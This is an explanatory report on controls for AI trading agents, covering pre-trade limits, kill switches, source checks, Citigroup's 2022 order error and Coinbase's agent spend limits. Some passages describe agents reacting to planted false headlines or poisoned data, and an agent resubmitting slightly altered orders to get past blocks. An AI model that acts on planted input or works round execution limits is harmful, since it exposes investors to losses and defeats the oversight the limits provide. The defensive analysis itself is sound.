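# Kill switches, execution limits and multi-source verification for AI systems in trading and market analysis

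## How an AI trading agent reaches the market

A trading agent is an AI system that decides on trades and can send orders or hand them to software that does. Most run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior official at FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, lists "trade execution agents" among the systems those firms have begun to explore. Ruppert describes AI agents in general as programs that plan, decide and act toward a goal without predefined rules.

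Three types of control restrict the harm a trading agent can do: limits on what it may execute, switches that stop it, and checks of market-moving information against several sources. Many such controls come from conventional algorithmic trading, where software has placed orders by fixed rules for decades. Each type acts at a particular point between a piece of news and a completed trade.

### The path of one order

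Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into a brokerage account, connects an agent to it and tells the agent to buy shares in mid-sized manufacturers when good news comes out. One morning a headline says that one of these companies has won a large contract. Its shares trade at $50.

The agent first takes in prices, the contents of the account, and text such as news, company filings and social-media posts. The US online broker Robinhood (2026) announced agents for its own app that draw by default on dozens of market data sources and on the customer's portfolio. Customers can subscribe to more sources, including a feed that picks up emerging stories from social-media chatter about thousands of US stocks. A source check can run at this stage, before any text reaches the model. It can look for provenance (evidence of where an item came from and whether anyone altered it on the way) or corroboration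 (confirmation by a second source that did not copy the first). The check can also run after the decision, as a rule that no order based on a news item goes out until a second source has confirmed the item.

The model then decides what to do, which can be a simple step. In the experiments in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the model received the last price, the price changes of the past five minutes, its current holding with the profit or loss, a cap on the number of shares and sometimes a headline. It had to answer with one order: buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. At this point the order is only text and has not reached the market. The cap is also only text, and if a limit appears only in the model's instructions, the model may not follow it, as with any other instruction.

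If the model's answer is to buy 100 shares, software outside the model turns it into an order, an instruction to a broker to buy or sell a stated quantity of a security. A market order trades at once at the best price available. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, here perhaps $50.20, and waits if nobody offers that price or a better one. At Robinhood, an outside agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, which The Information describes as a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services.

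An agent's execution authority is the set of orders and transfers that such a connection makes technically possible, regardless of its instructions. An agent instructed to buy only shares in manufacturers can still buy shares in a bank if the account and the connection allow it. The agent's operator can therefore add pre-trade checks to the connection, so that software tests each order before it reaches the market and can block any order that fails.

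The broker also runs its own pre-trade checks. The most basic check is whether the account has enough money to pay for the order. The order has a notional value of about $5,000, which is the market value of the position (the amount of a security an account holds) that it would buy. With $10,000 in cash, the order passes. In a margin account, the broker lends money against the investor's holdings, so $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 of the broker's can support a $20,000 position. If that position falls by 10%, the investor loses $2,000, a fifth of what they put in. Unlike a cap on the investor's own cash, a cap on notional value takes the borrowed money into account.

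Professional firms check more than whether an account can pay for an order. Their checks include price collars (which reject an order priced too far from the market), maximum order sizes and position limits, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets. These checks work the same way whether a person, a formula or a language model produced the order, because they run outside the AI and test only the order.

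An order that passes goes to an exchange or another trading venue, which matches it with orders from the other side. If one seller offers 60 shares at $50.10 and the next seller wants $50.30, the limit order at $50.20 buys 60 shares, and that part of the order is filled. The other 40 shares stay on the exchange's list of waiting orders until a seller accepts $50.20, the order expires or someone cancels it. The exchange also has its own circuit breaker, which pauses trading in one security or in the whole market.

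Other stops can act earlier on the path. The investor can disconnect the agent, and the broker can refuse its orders. A full kill switch stops new orders and cancels those not yet filled. Disconnecting the agent may only stop new orders, so the order for the remaining 40 shares could still be open and fill an hour later with no agent to react.

The broker reports the 60 shares back, and the agent's next decision starts from the new position. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, describes this cycle as perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the results of each trade feeding the next decision. Research has covered execution less fully than the earlier stages. Only 80 of the 185 studies tested a system that issues trades and measured how those trades performed, and only 47 of those 80 specified how a decision would have become an executed trade.

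At a professional firm, the language model is usually further from the exchange than in the retail example, where one piece of software separates the model's answer from the broker. FMSB describes a currency dealer whose language models turn news, central-bank data and analyst reports into signals of market sentiment. A second layer of models combines these signals with prices and the dealer's positions to produce forecasts and cost estimates. Pricing and execution algorithms use those to decide how, where and when to trade, and automated checks on position, size and price come last. The dealer keeps the language models several steps away from clients and venues because they are slow.

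### How a language-model agent differs from a conventional algorithm

A conventional trading algorithm works on numbers. One common type uses a forecast of trading volume to split a large order into small pieces over the day, and it normally sends the same pieces when given the same data. A language-model agent also reads text, so anyone who can publish something the agent will read has a way to influence its trades. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published agent designs, and 14 of them take news as an input.

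An agent's behaviour also depends on its language model. Wang and Saxena showed three models 108 market snapshots, three times each, at a setting that leaves some chance in the choice of words. With no headline and a newly bought position, Google's gemini-3.5-flash bought more shares after a price fall in at most 67% of answers. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash sold in 89% of answers when the price had dropped 6% and the position was already losing money. Each percentage is based on nine answers, three for each of three stocks, so some of the variation in a model's answers may come from the stock rather than chance. The differences between models are harder to attribute to either, so a customer who picks a different model may also be picking a different trading strategy.

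This is hard to reconcile with how firms approve trading models. FMSB expects validation to show, at a minimum, that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. An agent that may buy on one run and hold on the next fails that test for any single order, though a firm can still measure how often it does each. Ruppert similarly argues that supervision assumes a transparency and predictability that AI agents may lack. For complex models, FMSB's approach is to focus less on explaining their reasoning and more on independent controls and output monitoring.

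Wang and Saxena took typical reaction times for several trading styles from earlier literature and measured one AI system's reaction time themselves.

| Type of trading | Typical time to react or decide |
|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | under 0.0001 seconds |
| Ordinary algorithmic trading | under 0.1 seconds |
| Trading within the day | about 1 second |
| Trading over days or weeks | about 10 seconds |
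| TradingAgents (measured) | over 240 seconds |

TradingAgents is a popular open-source system in which models in several roles, including analysts, researchers and a risk team, debate before a trade. The measured time is the median of five complete runs with the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning, so other configurations will be slower. An agent that calls a model only once per decision should be quicker than this elaborate design.

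A four-minute delay matters much more after a headline than it does to an investor who rebalances once a month. If the manufacturer's shares have gone from $50 to $52 by the time the agent decides, a market order for 100 shares costs $200 more than at the price the model was given, and the limit order at $50.20 does not trade. If the agent also has to reason about whether to stop trading, that decision is delayed as much as any other. An automatic halt avoids this delay by using a fixed rule on prices, losses or system health to freeze new orders without calling the model.

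### Analysis and execution

Many AI systems in finance cannot trade. They summarise research, draft documents or forecast prices, and their output goes to a person or to other software. FMSB found that the most commonly cited use of AI in trading is to produce inputs, such as price forecasts or estimates of how easily a security will trade, for conventional software that deals with the market. AI that chooses a trading venue or splits up an order is closer to execution because its output is a trading decision.

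Whether an AI system is doing analysis or execution depends on what happens to its output, and that can change without any change to the AI. In one FMSB case study, a system reads a firm's notes, emails and call records about a client and suggests a change to the prices the client gets. The suggestion sometimes goes to a salesperson and sometimes straight into the pricing software. FMSB warns that people can come to rely on AI summaries without applying their own judgement, so the salesperson may not be much of a check.

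Research software can become a trading agent in a similar way. Seven of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena studied have official code releases. These produce decisions or run tests on past data, but none can send an order. Anyone who connects their output to a brokerage account has built a trading agent and also has to supply the limits, because none of the seven enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the model.

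The controls therefore have to match what the system produces. A system that only writes analysis has no orders to block, so the useful check is on its sources. Execution limits and kill switches belong with whatever sends the order, even if that is an old, simple program acting on a new signal.

### How far use has spread

Retail customers got direct access first. Robinhood (2026) opened to outside agents on 27 May 2026, at first for shares only, through a separate account that the customer funds. The agent can place orders there without the customer's input on each one. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. Robinhood said that by 29 September over 150,000 customers had opened one, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Tool use is a poor measure of trading, since agents also use tools to look up data.

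Robinhood had 28.7 million customers with funded accounts in the third quarter, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*, so roughly one in 190 had an agentic account. That share could rise quickly because the agents Robinhood announced in September need no technical setup, and Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, expected them to be available to millions of users. These built-in agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off.

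Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* names Webull, Public.com and eToro as other platforms offering related services. It also lists Coinbase for Agents, which the crypto exchange announced in June, and notes that older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE are absent.

Professional firms appear more cautious. In February 2026 FMSB wrote that generative AI, which includes language models, was not understood to be in use in direct trading, and that no market-facing AI ran with full autonomy. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given in June, Breeden (2026) likewise said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden's source is the FMSB review, which rests on conversations with FMSB's own members, so the two statements are not fully independent. Ruppert, who held discussions with US brokerage firms,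 offers some separate support, describing agents as moving from concept into early practical deployment.

### What can go wrong, and which control answers it

The agent can make mistakes, such as misreading its instructions, using an old price or ordering 1,000 shares instead of 100. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that agents can misinterpret instructions and behave unexpectedly, and that their strategies may be hard to stop in real time. Execution limits are the main safeguard against these mistakes. A cap on order size blocks the 1,000-share order without anyone having to work out why the agent submitted it, and a kill switch stops a series of smaller mistakes that each fall within the cap.

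False input is a different problem, because the agent may reason well from a report that someone invented. The resulting order can look normal, with the right size, a sensible price and a permitted stock. Limits cap the loss, but only a check on the source addresses the cause. *AI in Capital Markets*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists poisoned data as a risk to capital markets as a whole.

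Many agents can also respond alike to the same triggers, which Breeden warned could amplify swings in a market already under stress. Each order may be small, permitted and based on true information, so order-size limits and source checks can let them all through. Automatic halts address this problem, as do loss limits, which stop an agent from trading once it has lost a set amount. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, requiring a second source kept agents from selling on a fake headline but had no effect when they sold in response to falling prices.

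## Limits on the size, price and rate of orders

A pre-trade check compares a few numbers, such as the quantity and price of an order, with preset limits. UK and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to run most of these checks. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade body, recommends the same checks for AI as for older trading technology. The trader, the broker and the exchange may each run the same check with a different limit.

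### What each check tests

The table shows the test each check applies, with limits for an imaginary account that holds $100,000 in cash. The account cannot borrow money or sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less).

| Check | A buy order passes if | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order volume | shares in the order ≤ limit | 500 shares |
| Maximum order value | shares × price ≤ limit | $10,000 |
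| Price band | gap between order price and reference price ÷ reference price ≤ limit | 2% |
| Position limit | shares held + unfilled buy orders + this order, by value, in one company ≤ limit | $20,000 |
| Total exposure limit | the same sum across all companies ≤ limit | $60,000 |
| Order-rate limit | new orders submitted this minute, with this one ≤ limit | 10 orders |
| Duplicate check | no recent order has the same company, side, quantity and price | past minute |
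| Daily loss limit | account value at the start of the day − account value now < limit | $3,000 |

A volume cap limits only the number of shares, so an order for 500 shares at $2 counts the same as one for 500 shares at $2,000. A value cap limits the number of shares multiplied by the price. A market order doesn't specify a price, so the software has to use the current market price, perhaps with a margin added in case the price moves.

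Neither cap checks whether an order's price is reasonable. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the US markets regulator's rule on broker checks, gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a value cap treats them the same, and a volume cap is even less likely to stop the wrong one. A price band stops it because $2,000 is far from the market price. A market order has no set price to check against the band, but the software can convert it into a limit order priced at the band's edge. The band also depends on a current reference price.

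The position limit and the total exposure limit apply to what the account already holds and has on order. They do not measure how similar the holdings are, so $60,000 of shares spread over three manufacturers may all lose value on the same bad news. FIA treats position limits as a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading, because a firm that trades through several systems may not have an accurate total of its positions at the start of the day.

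A rate limit stops a burst of orders but not a slow mistake, such as one wrong order a minute. The UK version of the EU rules, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a cap on messages that covers new orders, changes and cancellations, but FIA advises that a rate limit should never reject a cancellation. The example counts only new orders because an agent that has used up its quota on faulty orders still needs to withdraw them.

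Duplicate checks help when an agent gets no confirmation and sends its order again. A check for exact copies misses an order that differs by one share, while a looser check would refuse some repeats that the agent intended. Firms can also cap how many times a strategy trades and then re-enters the market. When a strategy reaches the cap, the software disables it until an authorised person turns it back on. This would catch a loop even if the quantities vary.

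The daily loss limit is based on the value of the account rather than the details of orders, so it can stop a series of bad trades that each look normal. But it only takes effect after the losses have occurred, and it leaves the agent's existing positions unchanged.

### A run of faulty orders

Suppose the agent starts the day with no holdings and then malfunctions. Within one minute it submits the orders below, most of them for the manufacturer whose shares trade at $50. The price band allows orders from $49 to $51. The accepted orders at $49.90 remain unfilled because sellers want $50.

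| Order | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy 1,000 shares at $50 | The agent meant 100 | Refused by the volume and value caps |
| 2. Buy 50 shares at $100 | The agent swapped quantity and price | Refused by the price band, though the value is only $5,000 |
| 3. Buy 150 shares at $49.90 | The agent misread a headline | Accepted, $7,485 on order |
| 4. Buy 150 shares at $49.90 | No confirmation came, so the agent repeated order 3 | Refused by the duplicate check |
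| 5. Buy 151 shares at $49.90 | The agent tried again with one more share | Accepted, $15,019.90 on order |
| 6. Buy 152 shares at $49.90 | The agent tried once more | Refused by the position limit, as the total would be $22,604.70 |
| 7 to 26. Buy $1,000 of shares in each of 20 other companies | The agent entered a loop | Four accepted, then 16 refused by the rate limit |

The loop can continue when the next minute begins. At ten accepted orders a minute, the agent gets 40 more through by the fifth minute, which brings its total exposure to $59,019.90. The total exposure limit then blocks the next $1,000 order. The maximum order value would never have stopped the loop, because each of the loop's 44 accepted orders was a tenth of that cap.

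Conventional algorithms split large orders on purpose, which creates the same weakness. In a February 2026 briefing (available on the Dutch regulator AFM's site), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said it expects firms to apply limits to the original order, to each piece and to the running total of the pieces, so that a loop cannot trade more than the original order. An agent that makes a new decision each time may have no original order to compare against, in which case the firm has to rely on its position and exposure limits instead.

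Order 6 also shows why unfilled orders must count toward the position limit. If the limit counted only shares the account already held, the agent could keep resubmitting the order with one more share each time. Ten such orders, from 150 to 159 shares, would be worth about $77,000. A brief dip to $49.90 could fill all of them and leave the account with almost four times its position limit. *Resilience of Trading Systems* therefore requires firms to include every order in the calculation as soon as they send it. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the SEC likewise took the view that brokers should measure credit limits on orders entered, including those not yet executed. An unfilled sell order should also not offset an unfilled buy order, because the market may fill only the buy order.

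### The worst loss that remains

An agent can also lose money without building up a position. If it buys 196 shares at $51 and sells them at $49, the two edges of the price band, it loses $392. The purchase costs $9,996, just within the value cap. The agent can repeat this with one share fewer each time to get past the duplicate check. After eight rounds, which take 16 orders and less than two minutes, it has lost $3,080 and the daily loss limit stops it. The limit resets the next morning, so the agent can lose a similar amount every day until someone fixes it.

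The worst case for a single day combines this kind of loss with a fall in the value of the agent's holdings. Suppose the agent loses just under the $3,000 that would trigger the daily loss limit and holds $60,000 of shares when the market closes. If the shares were worthless the next morning, the total loss would be just under $63,000 before fees. A 20% overnight fall is more plausible and would bring the total to just under $15,000, almost five times the daily loss limit.

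In general, the worst loss is the loss limit plus the product of the exposure limit and the largest percentage price fall possible before anyone acts. The exposure limit therefore matters more in a sudden fall. An account that can sell short has no maximum loss, because a share price can rise indefinitely. If the investor borrows money to trade, the exposure limit may be higher than their own funds, and they could end up owing money to the broker.

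### Where the numbers come from

These limits depend on accurate numbers. If the software takes its figures from the agent, and the agent misses a message about a completed trade, a $15,000 position could look like zero. The position limit would then allow another $20,000. A false statement on a web page could have the same effect if the agent relied on it. The software should get holdings, unfilled orders and prices from the broker or the exchange, with no language model in between.

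FIA recommends that firms compare their own records with a "drop copy", a report of their trades that the exchange produces in near real time, and act at once on any difference. The SEC requires brokers to keep direct control of the limits on their customers' orders, because a customer who controlled its own limits "would be policing itself". The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can edit the file that stores its limits.

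Sometimes a number that a check needs is missing. FIA recommends that systems block orders when market data look stale or unreasonable, and refuse any order in an instrument that has no size limit. An order that the software cannot value should fail the value check. Otherwise, a program that replaces a missing price with −1 will calculate a negative order value, which is below any cap. At Citigroup in 2022, such a −1 helped to hide the size of a $444 billion mistake from the trader who made it.

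### The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators investigated the error and described it in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). It happened on a bank holiday at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the US bank's London trading firm. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk this created for Citigroup, a trader set out to sell a basket of European shares, starting with $58 million worth.

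The tool that normally calculated such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly, which accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Because each unit was worth $7,684.40, the system created a basket of 349 orders in 13 countries with a notional value of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

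The trader then checked one field that should have displayed the value of the basket. The field's price feed was down, so the system multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 came from hard blocks, which refuse an order outright. The other 646 were soft warnings, which the trader could override. One soft warning concerned the total value of the basket but gave no figure because the market data were missing. The trader could have cancelled everything, but overrode the soft warnings without reading the full list. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

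| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered in the order system | 349 | $444 billion |
| Refused by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began to trade, then suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution system used an algorithm that limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day and offering only small parts of each order at a time. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the error coincided with the fall.

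The people monitoring the orders did not stop them. The team that normally watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it searched the news for an explanation of the falling market but did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. The trader had noticed at 09:07 that the trading desk's risk position was wrong, and cancelled the basket at 09:10 after several attempts.

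Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total. Both fines include a 30% discount because the firm settled.

### Hard blocks and soft warnings

Citigroup's London desk had a hard block of $2 billion on each order and a soft warning at $100 million for a whole basket. The average order in the faulty basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so the block on single orders could let most of them through. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled every order.

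Citigroup added the $4 billion block to the London system 11 days after the error. It also reduced the cap on single orders to $250 million. The lower cap alone would not have been enough, because 349 orders of $250 million total about $87 billion.

A limit of $4 billion is 69 times the value of the basket that the trader wanted to sell, so a hard block can leave plenty of room for ordinary business and still stop an extreme mistake. But if the trader had typed one extra zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million, which is below the limit, and the order would have triggered only soft warnings.

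ESMA does not count a block as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders also should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. *Resilience of Trading Systems* allows a firm to send an order that its own checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk department has to verify the order, and a designated person has to authorise it.

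Soft warnings work best when they interrupt the trader. ESMA suggests that the trader should have to take some action to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order, and that monitoring staff should also see it. Re-entering the order might have exposed the mistake at Citigroup.

The effect of a soft warning is less clear when a language model receives it. A model that can dismiss the warning may repeat the mistake that triggered it. Either a person needs to decide whether to override the warning, or the soft limit has to block the order as a hard limit would. An agent may also respond to a hard block by changing the order slightly and trying again, as it did with order 5 in the example, so a series of refusals is a reason to suspend the agent and investigate.

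### Survivability-Aware Execution

Software can also reduce an order to a permitted size. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, propose a system of this type called Survivability-Aware Execution. It sits between the agent and the program that sends orders to the exchange. It treats every request as untrusted, because a hostile message or a malicious add-on may have influenced the agent. For each request, the system answers ALLOW, LIMIT or BLOCK, as follows:

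1. It estimates the probability that the agent is escalating its risk, based on its recent trades and the state of the account.
2. It classes the market as calm, volatile or extreme.
3. It calculates a budget for the order, with separate caps on size, leverage (the position divided by the investor's own money) and other features. Each cap is the default cap × a market factor × an account factor × a trust factor. The trust factor falls if an add-on comes from a doubtful source or has wide powers, or if a monitor has detected signs of planted instructions.
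4. It goes through a list of rules, and the first one that matches sets the answer.
5. If the answer is BLOCK, it rejects the request or permits only a trade that reduces risk. Otherwise it changes the request to the nearest order within the budget.
6. It drops the order if the agent is trading too often, and may split it into smaller pieces. It also enforces a cap on how far the price may move against the order and a list of permitted tools and trading venues, and logs the decision.

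In the paper's example, an agent asks for leverage of 5 and half of the default maximum size, in an extreme market and with low trust. The default leverage cap is 3. The market factor of one third and the trust factor of 0.5 would reduce the cap to 0.5, but the system uses a minimum of 1. The size factors are 0.5 and 0.4, so the system returns LIMIT with leverage of 1 and 20% of the default size. The trust factor doesn't affect the final leverage because the market factor alone reduces the cap to 1.

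Reducing an order makes sense if the order is reasonable but too large, and is less suitable if the order is a mistake. In the earlier example, the agent ordered 1,000 shares instead of 100. Reducing that order to fit a $10,000 cap would still buy 200 shares, twice the intended number, whereas refusing it would buy none.

Borjigin and colleagues tested the system on past prices of bitcoin and ether perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that traders often buy with borrowed money. The prices came from the crypto exchange Binance, at 15-minute intervals from 1 September to 1 December 2025. A simulator added fees, funding payments and the cost of moving the price. The team mixed the agent's normal requests with attacks that broke its limits, used unauthorised tools, came too fast or took on risk in an extreme market.

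| Version | Largest fall from a peak | Attacks that got through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 46.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary fixed limits | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% |
| Budgets that adjust to the market | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Budgets plus waiting times | 3.6% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Full system | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% |

Ordinary fixed limits on leverage, position size and order rate, with a stop-loss, achieved about 80% of the full system's reduction in the largest fall. The full system's trust factor and other extra checks reduced that fall very little beyond what the budgets achieved. They helped more against attacks, but almost three quarters of attacks still got through. Borjigin and colleagues explain that most of these were close to a threshold, or looked permissible and were harmful only in context. The tuning procedure also accepted any settings that let through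 up to 80% of attacks.

Some of the improvement probably comes from trading smaller amounts. The average return was negative both with no controls and with the full system, and a losing strategy loses less when its positions are smaller. A system that blocked every order would have had no fall. Comparing the full system with one that only cut every order by the same proportion would show how much the more elaborate rules contribute.

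The zero in the last column may also understate how often the system interfered with legitimate orders. The system often answers LIMIT in doubtful cases, and a legitimate order that it reduced to a fifth of its size may not count as blocked. The experiment cannot show that the system prevents liquidation, which is when an exchange closes a trader's positions because too little money is left to support them, since no version was liquidated, even with no controls. The test covered two closely related assets over three months, and its attackers did not adapt to the refusals they received.

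### When a limit blocks the safer order

Tight limits can also cause losses, as another Citigroup case in the PRA notice shows. In May 2018 a client wanted to move its shares from another bank to Citigroup, which meant Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The two orders offset each other, so together they carried almost no risk.

Both orders were above the exchange's limit of €20 million, and the exchange rejected them. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no limit on the price, into the closing auction, but the second part was too late. Nobody noticed until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The limit worked as designed on each order,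 but neither the exchange's check nor Citigroup's monitoring system linked the two orders.

A retail agent can run into a simpler version of the problem. Suppose it holds 400 of the manufacturer's shares, worth $20,000, when bad news arrives. With a $10,000 value cap, it needs at least two orders to sell them. If the price drops to $45 while the reference price is still $50, the 2% band blocks any sale at the new price. If the fall has triggered the daily loss limit, the agent cannot sell at all.

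One solution is to let through orders that only reduce a position. In an account that cannot sell short, a sell order passes this test if its shares plus those in unfilled sell orders do not exceed the shares held. The test needs no price, so it still works when the data feed is down. The exemption should not cover every check, because a price band still protects the agent from selling at an absurd price, and an agent that has misread the news could use the exemption to sell everything.

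The exemption also does not account for hedges, which are trades that offset the risk of other trades. The $58 million sale that Citigroup's trader intended in 2022 was a hedge, and it would have reduced the firm's overall risk even if the firm did not own the shares. A rule that checks each share separately could block it. To allow hedges, the software has to calculate the risk of the whole portfolio, which takes more data and leaves more room for error.

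Firms may also respond to a tight limit by loosening it and then forget to tighten it again. Citigroup's execution system suspended sales of a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error of May 2022, when the system suspended only eight of the faulty orders. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days after the error. ESMA expects firms to record how often each check is triggered and to use those figures when they review their limits. It also expects them to take account of trading signals from AI, including signals that can differ for the same input.

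## Accounts, permissions and approvals for outside agents

When a customer connects ChatGPT or Claude to a brokerage account, the customer and the broker can restrict the connection, but neither can inspect the AI company's software. The customer can give the agent a separate account, a revocable credential and a narrow set of permissions, and on some platforms can approve each trade.

### How a customer grants limited authority

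The customer starts by moving some money into a separate account and giving the agent access only to that. If the account holds $2,000 and cannot borrow or sell short, the agent can lose at most $2,000, even if every other control fails.

The customer then signs in on the broker's own page to give the agent access. The broker issues the AI app its own credential, so the agent never receives the password. At the crypto exchange Coinbase, the customer also chooses which portfolios the agent may use on the approval screen. People who run an agent from a command line instead create an API key, a code that identifies a program to Coinbase. Either way, the customer can revoke the agent's access without changing the password. Clearing the chat or deleting the agent's instructions for using Coinbase does not revoke access.

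An agent's permissions are attached to its credential. At Coinbase, an agent needs read access to look up balances, orders and prices, and write access to place orders or move funds. An API key can allow trades without allowing transfers. Coinbase checks the permissions every time the agent uses a tool. Read access is enough for an agent that only writes research.

A ban on withdrawals keeps the money inside the customer's own accounts. Coinbase's tools don't let an agent withdraw crypto or cash, except to pay data providers from a fixed catalogue up to 5 USDC at a time (a USDC is a digital token worth about a dollar). Coinbase warns that these payments are irreversible and that its servers don't enforce a research budget set by instructing the agent. At the maximum price, 200 payments would cost about $1,000.

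Agents cannot always be confined to a separate portfolio or account. Coinbase's isolated portfolios work only for spot crypto (coins the customer owns outright). US futures are available only in the customer's default portfolio, so an agent that trades them needs access to it. At Webull, another retail broker, the agent connects to the customer's primary account, and Finder, a comparison site, found no separate sub-account in the company's disclosures.

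### Coinbase's spend limits

Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026 and compared the service to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account. Caps on trade size were not yet available at launch; Coinbase announced them on 11 November. Customers can now set a maximum value for each order and for all orders combined over the past 24 hours.

Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers. According to the payments news site The Paypers, an agent can read the limits but cannot change them, because that requires the customer's own login, with a password and two-factor authentication. An agent could change them, however, if the customer also let it control a browser that was logged in to Coinbase.

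Suppose a customer sets limits of $1,000 per order and $3,000 per 24 hours, and the agent then makes these requests within an hour.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Buy $900 of ether with a limit order | Accepted, $2,100 left |
| Raise that order to $1,500 before it fills | Refused, over the limit per order |
| Buy $1,000 of bitcoin | Accepted, $1,100 left |
| Buy another $1,000 of bitcoin | Accepted, $100 left |
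| Buy $500 of ether | Refused, with a message that $100 is left |
| Buy a coin that Coinbase cannot value | Refused |
| Cancel the ether order | Allowed, as cancellations always are |

The 24-hour limit counts trades made in the 24 hours before each order. If it reset at midnight instead, an agent could trade $3,000 at 23:59 and another $3,000 two minutes later. But the limit doesn't cap the size of a position, so the agent could still build up $21,000 of bitcoin in a week if the portfolio had enough money.

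A limit of zero pauses all the agent's orders. If a limit applies, Coinbase also refuses orders it cannot value. A customer who never opens the settings page has no limits set, and so has neither a cap on the agent's orders nor this check.

Coinbase can also prevent duplicate orders, but only if the agent reuses the original identification code when it resends an order. Coinbase then returns the existing order instead of creating a second one.

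### Orders that pass the limits

Coinbase values a market order when the agent submits it, and leaves out fees. If ether trades at $2,000, a market order for half an ether passes a $1,000 limit. If the order then fills at $2,060, the customer pays $1,030 plus fees. An agent can avoid this by specifying how many dollars to spend instead of how much ether to buy. Market orders for US futures can't be set in dollars, so the agent would need a limit order to cap the price.

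The exemptions leave a larger gap. The spend limits do not cover orders that close a position, or the stop-loss and take-profit exits that an agent attaches to an order (a take-profit exit sells once the price has risen to a set level). They also do not cover transfers between the customer's own portfolios, so an agent with access to two portfolios and permission to move funds could add money to the one it trades from.

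The exemption for closing a position also applies when the reason for selling is false. Suppose an agent reads an invented report that hackers have emptied a large exchange, and decides to sell everything. If it holds $10,000 of futures, the exemption lets it sell them all despite a $1,000 limit. For some of its derivatives, Coinbase defines closing in *private/close_position* as a "reduce-only" order, which can shrink a position but cannot open or increase one. This prevents the agent from using the exemption to take on a new position, but not from selling everything it holds.

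The answer is less clear for coins that the customer owns outright. The spend limits apply to spot orders, so an ordinary order to sell $10,000 of ether would fail. The agent could sell $3,000 in three orders and would have to keep the other $7,000 until the next day. However, according to Coinbase's *Close Position*, a separate command closes "any open positions" in a product. Coinbase's description of its agent limits does not define a position for spot holdings. If the command works on spot holdings, the agent could sell the whole $10,000 at once.

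Until they have checked, customers should assume that a full sale can get past a per-order limit. One way to check is to set a limit of $5 per order and ask the agent to close a $10 holding of ether, first with an ordinary sell order and then with the closing command.

### The auto-stop announced in November

Coinbase's November announcement also included an "auto-stop", a loss limit for the agent's portfolio. The customer sets a percentage, and if the portfolio falls by more than that, the agent "stops placing trades until you turn trading back on", according to Coinbase (quoted in PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026). Unlike a daily loss limit, the auto-stop would keep a faulty agent out of the market until the customer acts.

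It is unclear whether the auto-stop is available yet. The Paypers listed it among the controls already available in November, but at the start of December Coinbase's guide to agent limits covered only the two spend limits, permissions and the ban on withdrawals. The feature may be live and the guide out of date, or Coinbase may still be rolling it out. Customers can check for the setting in their own accounts before relying on it. The announcement also included a choice of which products an agent can trade, but The Paypers reported that this had not launched.

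Neither news report gives the starting point for measuring the loss. If a portfolio starts at $10,000, rises to $12,000 and then falls, a 5% threshold stops the agent at $11,400 when measured from the peak and at $9,500 when measured from the start.

### Robinhood's dedicated account

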